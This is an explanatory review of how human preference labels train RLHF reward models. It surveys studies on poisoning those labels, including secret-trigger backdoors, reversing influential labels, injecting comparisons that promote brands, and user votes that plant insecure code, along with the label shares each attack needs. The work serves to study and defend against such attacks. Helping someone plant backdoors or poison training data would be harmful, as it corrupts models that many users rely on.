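# Independent annotators and limits on each labeller's share as protection for the RLHF reward signal

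## How preference labels become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to give responses that people prefer. Developers show people two or more responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a second model to those choices, then use its scores to train the language model further. The people choosing define what counts as a good response, so nobody has to write a definition, but a person who chooses badly, by accident or on purpose, can skew what the language model learns.

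One precaution is to have several people judge the same responses without consulting each other, and another is to limit how much of the data any one person supplies. How much these help depends on how people's choices are used to train a model. A *labeller* is a person or account that supplies choices (papers also write annotator, rater or crowdworker). An *item* is one prompt with the responses under comparison, and a *preference label* is one labeller's choice of the better response on one item. The *reward model* is a separate model that learns from the labels to score responses.

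Many people still do this work. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI and rate sets of responses to them, and that Anthropic also uses human review. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Language models also supply many labels. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people outside the companies don't know how the work is divided between human and AI labels for the latest models.

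### The pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, most of them written by labellers. They then sampled between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 preference labels from one person. These labels are strongly correlated, so 36 of them provide much less information than 36 independent judgements. The correlation caused the reward model to overfit when the team shuffled all the labels into one dataset, so the team processed each ranking as a unit instead.

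This stage used about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the team replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model to give the higher number to the preferred response in each pair.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In outline, training maximises

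average of r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on some 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The reward model stood in for the labellers.

A labeller influences the language model through the reward model's generalisation: a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses, including responses no human ever reads. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, even when the score is mistaken. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers optimised summaries increasingly hard against a reward model. The summaries improved at first, but then human judges liked them less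 and less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. This happened with honest labels, and the KL penalty exists partly to limit it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same labels without a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

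### The Bradley–Terry model and the pull of a contrary label

A preference label gives an order and no amount. To get scores out of orders, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and most use one from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still lists it as the most common basis for reward models. Lambert derives it in two steps. Give each response a positive strength p, and suppose that people prefer a to b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Then write each strength as e raised to a score r. The result is

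P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which comes to minimising, over all labels, the loss

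L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Write Δ for the difference in the brackets. The slope of the loss is then

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ).

The size of this slope measures how strongly the label affects the scores at that point in training. It equals the probability that the current reward model gives to the option the labeller did not choose. A label therefore has nearly its maximum effect when it contradicts a confident prediction, and very little when it confirms one.

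| Current lead of a over b | Loss if the label favours a | Loss if the label favours b | Pull if the label favours a | Pull if the label favours b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on a preference dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, also gives the losses for leads of 1 and 3. At a lead of 3, a label against the leading response pulls twenty times as hard as a label for it. Suppose twenty labellers judge near-identical pairs at that point, and nineteen favour a. Their combined pull is 19 × 0.047, or about 0.90, while the one opposing label has a pull of 0.95. The lead therefore shrinks, because 5 per cent of the labels supply just over half of the total pull.

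The lead shrinks only to log(19), about 2.94, where the model predicts a 5% chance of someone choosing b, which is exactly the dissenters' proportion. In the long run, contrary labels therefore affect the prediction only in proportion to their share, as long as other people's labels on similar items push the other way. But developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, so the scores may not settle at this point. And where one labeller has supplied nearly all the labels on some kind of prompt, there are almost no other labels to counteract theirs.

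Removing the extra weight on labels that contradict the reward model would also weaken honest corrections, which depend on it as much as sabotage does. The same factor appears in the gradient of DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate.

Some projects also record how strongly the labeller prefers one response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes a variant that multiplies the loss by this strength. If the reward model scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the loss is 9.15 for a strong preference and 3.05 for a slight one. The argument for this variant is that people make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but less reassuring about a labeller who wants influence, because they can mark every preference as strong and give each one three times the weight of a slight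 preference.

### Four kinds of unwanted label

Labels go wrong for different reasons, and each reason leaves a different pattern in the data. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats careless mistakes, harmful opinions and deliberate poisoning as separate problems.

A *careless* label has little to do with the responses, because the labeller was tired, bored or hurrying through a job that paid per example. If such errors are random, they don't favour any particular kind of response, and collecting more labels helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend the researchers were studying held with a slightly looser fit, though they suspect that the noise takes more samples to average out. This noise is relatively harmless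 because it flips close calls more often than clear ones and never favours a particular bad answer. Real carelessness can favour one kind of response, for instance when hurried labellers all pick the longer one.

An *idiosyncratic* label is sincere but reflects a taste or opinion that few others share. For example, a labeller may dislike bullet points or read every medical caveat as evasion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a milder form of the problem. Labellers were asked for the best of four summaries, each with some flaw, so they had to trade one flaw against another. Honest labellers, including the researchers, struggled to do this consistently, which also made problem labellers hard to spot quickly. Labels from other people can average out a personal taste, but more labels from the same person do not, because the taste affects all of them.

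*Strategic* labels come from a labeller who has a real preference and overstates it to gain influence. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this labeller as someone who has one reward function but answers as if they had another. Even when each label is a binary choice, a labeller can exaggerate by choosing the response they prefer more consistently. A labeller who mildly prefers formal prose might honestly choose the formal response 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. By choosing it 95% of the time, the same labeller reports a lead of 2.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such labeller among many can ruin the outcome of an existing training method.

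The last kind is *malicious*, where the labeller wants the model to behave badly, either in general or in some chosen circumstance. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. One person can therefore supply both careless and malicious labels, so the categories describe labels better than they describe people. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for sabotage scattered over ordinary items, because honest labels counteract it. But a labeller who concentrates on one narrow kind of prompt has far fewer honest labels working against them, and *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found effects from poisoning a small percentage of the data.

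*Poisoned* labels are the strategic and malicious ones, which a labeller gives deliberately to push the model towards their own goal.

### What the two safeguards are for

The first safeguard is *independent annotation*, in which several labellers judge the same item without seeing each other's labels or coordinating, and their errors have no common cause. The number of labellers on an item is its *redundancy*. Independent annotation mainly corrects careless labels, since two people rarely make the same mistake on the same item unless something pushes them both towards it. It also dilutes idiosyncratic labels. It works against poisoned labels when honest labellers outnumber the poisoner on the item, and it creates a record of who disagrees with whom. It fails when errors share a cause. According to the 2023 survey, instructions to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead many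 labellers to favour evasive answers, and five labellers given the same bad instructions will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

The second safeguard is a *share cap*, an upper limit on *label share*, which is the fraction of all labels or of all training weight that comes from one labeller. The cap is meant to limit the harm from idiosyncratic, strategic and malicious labelling, where a person's labels are skewed in the same direction and the damage grows with their number. It does little about random carelessness, because a thousand random labels from one person are about as harmful as ten from each of a hundred people.

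### Why most items get one label

Neither safeguard is standard in the best-known published datasets. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, "for cost reasons". The summarisation team also usually collected one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible from its labellers, though it drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to check their agreement.

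For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowdworker opened a conversation with a model, chose between two responses, and continued from the chosen one, making about four comparisons per conversation. The same person wrote the prompt and ranked the responses, and nobody else labelled the item. The team spot-checked workers' writing but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for the money as a smaller dataset with more checking. When the team first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

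Three labels can cover three items once each or one item three times. A reward model has to score responses to prompts it has never seen, so covering more items is appealing, but the measured gain is modest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Human preference data is also expensive, and Lambert treats a contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one.

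Having different people write the prompts and label the responses would be a partial remedy. Rando and Tramèr suggest this to add robustness, and note that Bai and colleagues had not explored it because using one person per prompt gave good results. Lambert lists it as an open question because of a different concern, that people may reward responses that flatter their own writing. The practical obstacle is that a conversation has to continue in real time, which leaves no time for a second person to choose the next turn.

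In a hypothetical project, 100 labellers judge 100,000 items, with one label per item. If they split the work evenly, each supplies 1,000 labels, or 1% of the total. If 20 of them do 80% of the work, as at Anthropic, those 20 supply an average of 4,000 labels each, or 4%. A labeller with a 4% share is the only judge of 4,000 items, and there is no second label to show whether anyone else would have made the same choices. Putting three labellers on every item with the same budget would reduce the project to about 33,300 items and leave each labeller's share unchanged.

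## What one bad labeller can do, and with how many labels

The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst outputs doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. If 300 people split the labels evenly, each supplies a third of one per cent, and the other 299 people's labels mostly counteract that share. Researchers have found that the share of poisoned labels needed to change a model ranges from 0.3% to 25% or more, depending mostly on what the attacker wants and how much of the data they can write or inspect. An attacker needs a very large share to make a model worse across the board, but far less to plant one odd behaviour where nobody else is labelling.

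### A secret trigger in the prompts

Later studies compare themselves with the 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr. In that experiment, the attacker is a labeller on a project like Anthropic's, where nobody else labels the same items. The labeller wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. The finished model is meant to go along with any harmful request that contains the trigger and otherwise behave safely, so that nobody notices. To achieve this, the labeller puts the trigger in their own prompts and marks the harmful response as the better one.

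Rando and Tramèr simulated this on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, about 42,500 comparisons. They altered a random subset, trained reward models built on Llama 2, and counted how often each one scored the safer response higher. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) reward model gave these results:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned labels (approx.) | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
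|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 212 labels were enough to make the reward model favour the harmful response on most triggered pairs. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell, so a routine test would have missed the attack. A 13B reward model did no better, and several other trigger strings worked about as well.

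So few labels are enough because the trigger appears only in the attacker's prompts. The attacker supplies 0.5% of all labels but every label on triggered prompts, so no honest labels counteract them. The contractor's argument depends on other people rating the same kind of prompt, and here nobody else does.

The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to train 7B and 13B language models with PPO, then compared the answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. At both sizes the backdoor appeared once the poisoned share reached 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. At 3% it appeared only when the poison was confined to a single topic, murder, or when PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one. The single-topic backdoor had limited effect on other topics, and the two-pass backdoor was weaker than the one at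 5%.

Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. It probably is on a project that divides the work evenly among hundreds of labellers. But the 20 busiest workers in Anthropic's early data averaged about 4% each, so one of them could have passed the 3% mark alone, and two together could have passed 5%.

### Why the reward model gives way first

A reward model only has to rank two finished responses, while a language model has to write one. PPO can only reinforce answers that the language model already sometimes writes. If the language model refuses every request that contains the trigger, the reward model has no harmful answer to score. The attacker can't supply one, because labellers take no part in PPO.

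According to Rando and Tramèr, a larger share of poison helps the attack in two ways. It makes the reward model more confident in its inverted ranking, so a harmful answer earns a bigger reward, and it puts more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, so the language model has more chances to produce such an answer. Their results fit this account, since neither ranking accuracy nor the number of triggered prompts predicts the outcome alone. Between 4% and 5% poison, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts barely moved, yet the language model went from safe to compromised. Two passes at 3% expose the language model to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, but they produced a weaker backdoor.

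They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate frequent disagreement among honest labellers, though they did not test this. Their attack assumes that the developer reuses the labellers' prompts for PPO, which they call crucial. If the PPO prompts came from elsewhere, they would rarely include the trigger, and the attack would probably need more poison or fail.

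*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured what an attack needs at each stage. The attacker is an outsider who slips new comparisons into a public dataset, and so writes the responses as well as the labels. The attacker wants the model to mention a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a set of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). They also added the poisoned responses to the data for the initial fine-tuning. They used best-of-N instead of PPO. In this method, the language model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and the language model trains on the chosen responses. They repeated this three times.

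An attack counted as successful if the share of answers containing the intended mentions kept rising and reached at least 10%. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant favourable mentions, the target ended up in at least 95% of answers, often where it had nothing to do with the question. Criticism was harder to plant, and five of those attempts ended at 3% or less.

Whether an attack succeeded depended partly on how often the language model mentioned the target before best-of-N began. Every attack succeeded where that rate was above 5.3%. The reward model also had to score the poisoned response above the honest favourite on about 83% of pairs, with one exception. So someone who can poison only the reward model needs a target that the language model already mentions fairly often. In a further simulation, an unpoisoned reward model selected few of the poisoned answers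 until they made up a majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources, so that one attacker can't reach both.

### DPO and the 0.5% result

DPO has no separate reward model, so a poisoning attack has to work through one training stage instead of two. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the trigger attack on the same Anthropic data with three 7B models. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, again 212 labels, was enough.

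That result depends on which labels the attacker poisons. The researchers first trained a model on the complete, unpoisoned dataset and used it to identify the most influential items. They compared these with items picked at random, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 after five passes over the data, the ratings were:

| Poisoned share | Items picked at random | Items picked for influence |
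|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Randomly chosen poison had no more effect at 0.5% than at 0.1%. Influential items at 0.5% matched random ones at 4%, but only with long training; after two passes, their rating was 2.09. When an unpoisoned reward model was used as a second judge, the influential items at 0.5% came out somewhat less effective than random ones at 4%. Poisoning was also more effective with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

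An ordinary labeller sees only their own items and can't train a model on everyone else's, so the random column is closer to what they could do. In that column, DPO's threshold is close to PPO's. The 0.5% figure applies to an insider, or to someone attacking a dataset that anyone can download. Either would also need to know which model the developer will train, because the influential items for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, Mistral and Gemma.

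### Sabotage without a trigger

The contractor described simply picking the worst output on whatever they were given. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested something close to this on Mistral by reversing labels without changing the prompts. Reversing 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. They call even 25% impractical in the real world. One labeller among hundreds would supply a far smaller share, so the contractor's doubt looks justified for this kind of sabotage.

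That test checked whether a model had become broadly harmful, which is a demanding standard. Smaller shares of bad labels do measurable damage when they all push the model in the same direction. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can only reverse labels and wants longer answers, which cost more because AI companies commonly charge by length. The team reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, always on pairs where the longer response had lost. They then trained a 7B model with PPO.

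| Labels reversed | Average answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 7.4% |
| 5%, random among eligible pairs | 74 | 13.7% |
| 5%, selected to add length and spare safety | 86 | 9.9% |

The random version nearly doubled the proportion of harmful answers, although the attacker was not aiming for harm. The selected version increased length more and damaged safety less, which would make it harder to notice. The team also tried using questions that start with "How" as the trigger, which no filter for strange words would catch. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 70% of those questions and on 54% of the rest.

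Reversing 5% of the labels would take more than 5% of the labellers, because each one can reverse only the items they receive, and on many of those the longer response is already preferred. On a project with 300 people, this attack needs well over 15 who share the aim. A group might coordinate this, or a common bias towards long answers might have a similar effect without any coordination.

### The narrower the goal, the smaller the share

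*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest share of reversed labels, 0.3%. The attacker tries to make the reward model rank a particular response above or below the others. A company might do this to promote its own product, or someone might do it to bury vaccine information. On a 30,000-comparison version of PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing about 90 labels fully achieved either goal. The tests used hard cases, promoting the response that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

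They attribute this mainly to repetition in the data. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve the target or something similar, and a few dozen reversed labels can decide its score. The effect also persisted after PPO. Before the attack, the language model chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of labels reversed, and 99% of the time with 5% reversed. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that the 5% threshold applies to broad backdoors and that PPO offers less protection against attacks with a narrow target. Results outside language varied widely. Reversing 5% of labels was enough for complete success on Amazon product ratings, while in two of three simulated robot tasks even 10% worked only about half the time.

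Only 70 people labelled the full dataset. Wu and colleagues point out that four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. If all 70 labelled equal shares, even one person would label 1.4%, almost five times the 0.3% that the attack needed.

But the 90 reversed labels worked because they all bore on one response. If the project assigns items at random, a labeller with a 1.4% share would receive only one or two of those 90. Labellers who can choose their items or write their own prompts can concentrate on the target. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and change only part of the data and found that success declined fairly slowly, but they report this only for control tasks such as simulated robots and video games. How far random assignment protects a language dataset remains an open question.

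### Votes from ordinary users

Companies train their models on paid labellers' choices and also on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users give in everyday conversations. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked whether one user could exploit those votes to change what the model tells everybody else.

The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and vote, but the model writes every response. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the statement when it appears. The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned, and used it to train Zephyr, a 7B model, with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single votes instead of pairs. They then tested the model on questions that contained none of the manipulative instructions.

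In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and false financial headlines 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

But people usually ask chatbots open questions, and the false claims mostly didn't appear in the model's answers to those. With up to 5,000 votes, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the headlines. It took 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000 to get false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. With the original 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks switched off a check that protects internet connections. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned both ways of writing the code, so the votes only had to make the insecure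 one more likely, whereas the claims about the invented animal contradicted what it had learned.

The paper also repeats the animal experiment with DPO and describes the effect as comparable, but its figures are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. This makes insecure code the most worrying result. One determined user could easily cast 200 votes, but 200 was also 10% of this training set, and on a service with many millions of users one person's share would be minute. Whether that would protect the service depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the votes or a certain number of them.

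### Does poison work by share or by number?

Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary votes separately. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% with no poisoned votes. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and little on the number of ordinary ones. They attribute this to the poisoned votes all pushing the model in the same direction, while the ordinary votes are about other things and don't counteract them. If this holds at larger scale, collecting more data offers no protection, and a percentage cap on each labeller's share would let in more poisoned votes as the dataset grew.

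A theoretical result appears to contradict this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues about attackers who add comparisons to a fixed dataset. The number of poisoned comparisons needed to mislead the training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, which would mean that dilution works as the contractor supposed.

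Yang and colleagues' own results help to reconcile the two. They study attackers who reverse existing labels, in a simplified form of DPO where the model's preferences depend linearly on fixed features of each prompt and response. They start from the fact that reversing a label always changes the total pull on the model by the same amount. A reversal removes one label's pull and adds the opposite label's pull in the other direction, so the change is the sum of the two. In the Bradley–Terry figures from the previous section, that sum is 1 whatever the lead (0.05 and 0.95 at a lead of 3, 0.50 each when the responses are level).

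In their model, one reversal can shift the overall gradient by at most 2β. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the honest data at the point where the attacker wants training to end. It measures how hard the honest labels, together with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, pull away from that point. The attacker has to cancel it, so

number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β).

Because g is a sum over all the honest labels, its size depends on whether they bear on the attacker's goal. If they oppose it, each new batch of honest data adds to g, and the attacker needs proportionally more poisoned labels. This happens in the proof by Nika and colleagues, and also when the contractor chooses bad answers to ordinary prompts. If no honest label bears on the goal, only the penalty is left, and it doesn't grow with the dataset. A fixed number of poisoned labels can then be enough, as with Hillel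 and colleagues' false headlines or a trigger word that only the attacker uses.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. Roughly, the attacker fails when the honest labels' pull is strong and the available reversals push in different directions, so they don't reinforce one another. A developer could in principle use this to rule out a specific attack, though only for a target known in advance and in the simplified model. On small samples of Reddit preferences, their algorithms found effective attacks with 7 reversals among 50 comparisons (14%) and 10 among 401 (2.5%). The researchers had built both tests so that a successful attack existed, so these results are weak evidence of how often real data would allow one.

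### None of these studies tested redundancy or share caps

In all of the attacks above, each item of training data had a single label or vote. None of the seven studies added honest labellers to the poisoned items or limited how much one person could supply. Wu and colleagues recommend both safeguards, with many labellers each doing a small part of the work and a majority vote among several people on every query. However, they tested only automatic filters and a privacy technique, which did not stop the attack on the language data.

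The experiments still suggest where redundancy could help. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, two honest labellers given the same triggered item would see one safe and one harmful response and would usually choose the safe one. They would outvote the attacker, and the reward model would learn that the trigger changes nothing. User votes are harder to protect, because only one person sees the conversation. The comparisons that Baumgärtner and colleagues injected already had labels, so a developer would have to send them out for labelling again. Each honest label in their Reddit data reflected the votes of many people, but the poisoned comparisons never went through a vote.

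| Study | Attacker's goal | Training method | Poisoned share | Labels per item in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model favours harmful responses after a trigger | Reward model only | 0.5% | One |
| Rando and Tramèr | Language model gives harmful answers after a trigger | Reward model, then PPO | 5%; 3% for one topic or with longer training | One |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | Reward model, then PPO | 5% (only share reported) | One |
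| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a named target | Reward model, then best-of-N | 1% and 4.6%, plus poisoned fine-tuning data | One; for Reddit data, based on many votes |
| Wu and colleagues | One response scores above or below the others | Reward model only | 0.3% | One |
| Wu and colleagues | Language model chooses one particular response | Reward model, then PPO | 1% | One |
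| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | DPO | 0.5% if chosen using the full dataset; about 4% at random | One |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger | DPO | 25% if chosen using the full dataset; 50% at random | One |
| Hillel and colleagues | False claims or insecure code | KTO | 1% for false headlines in multiple choice; 10% for insecure code | One vote |
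| Yang and colleagues | A chosen change in the model's preferences | Simplified DPO | 2.5% and 14%, in tests built to allow an attack | One |

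## How much honest labellers disagree, and what that does to reward models

Honest labellers would usually contradict an attacker, but they also disagree with each other on roughly a quarter to two fifths of items in the best-known projects. A disagreement between two labellers is therefore weak evidence that either is dishonest, and a reward model has to learn from conflicting labels even when every labeller is honest.

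### Measuring agreement

The *agreement rate* is how often two labellers choose the same response on the same item. It flatters them, because two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if they kept their usual mix of answers but ignored the items. If each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With chance agreement at 50%, an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

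Kappa can be very low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how AI assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because anyone who accepts everything would agree with the second annotator that often. The check therefore gave no evidence that the two could agree on which cases were bad. The same can happen when labellers mark single responses as safe or unsafe and almost all are safe. It is less likely when they choose between two responses, as long as the software shuffles the order, because the answers then stay close to balanced.

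Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers, even when some skip items, and it can count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used kappa for two labels per item and switched to alpha when they combined four. When there are two options and each is chosen about equally often, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. For example, in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time. Alpha was 0.118, and the kappa formula gives 0.12.

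Under strong assumptions, agreement rates can also be converted into error rates. Suppose every item has a right answer, and each labeller finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% implies that each labeller is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% implies about 25%. These error rates can be compared with those in experiments that flip labels on purpose, though much honest disagreement is not error.

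### Published rates

Published agreement figures compare different people on different questions. Anthropic compared its researchers with its crowdworkers, while OpenAI compared InstructGPT's labellers with each other. Safe RLHF, a 2023 project that trained separate models for helpfulness and safety, tried asking labellers both a combined question and separate ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared one crowdworker with the majority of three others. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per item. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same items again after three days.

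| Project | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | κ 0.26 (calculated) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | κ 0.45 (calculated) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Held-out labellers with each other | 77.3% | κ 0.55 (calculated) |
| Safe RLHF, 2023: one combined question | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | κ 0.23 (calculated) |
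| Safe RLHF, 2023: helpfulness only | Crowdworkers with each other | 69.00% | κ 0.38 (calculated) |
| Safe RLHF, 2023: safety only | Crowdworkers with each other | 66.53% | κ 0.33 (calculated) |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | One crowdworker with a majority of three | 66% | not given |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Four labellers per item | not given | weighted κ 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Three to five labellers per item | not given | weighted κ 0.39 |
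| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Two students per item, "no preference" allowed | 59% | weighted κ 0.40 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Judges of persuasiveness with each other | 56.0% | α 0.12 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | The same person three days apart | 68.0% | not given |

The calculated values assume a balanced choice between two responses. Weighted kappa counts a reversal as worse than a disagreement about strength or a tie.

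The raw percentages are a poor guide to which labellers were most consistent. The students' 59% is lower than Anthropic's 63%, but the students had three options. Given how often they used each one, chance agreement was only about 36%, so they did better relative to chance. The 66% in *AlpacaFarm* comes from the 16 workers, out of 34, whom Dubois and colleagues kept because they had matched the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. Selection doesn't always raise agreement, though. InstructGPT's held-out labellers agreed with each other more than its training labellers did, even though only the training labellers had passed a screening test. Expertise doesn't eliminate disagreement either. On OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

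Agreement also depends on the question labellers are asked. It was lowest when the Safe RLHF team asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, which made them weigh helpfulness against safety. Researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of them when the two questions were separate, but under 80% when they were combined. A developer can therefore remove some disagreement by asking narrower questions.

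Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. In a test of just 75 comparisons, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that participants stuck with the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar inconsistency on 720 items from Anthropic's data. Their students rated each response separately and, at a different time, compared the responses in pairs. A student's two verdicts matched on 60% of items, while two different students comparing the same pair matched on 59%. Students mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats (the correlation was 0.2), so very few items were ambiguous in both.

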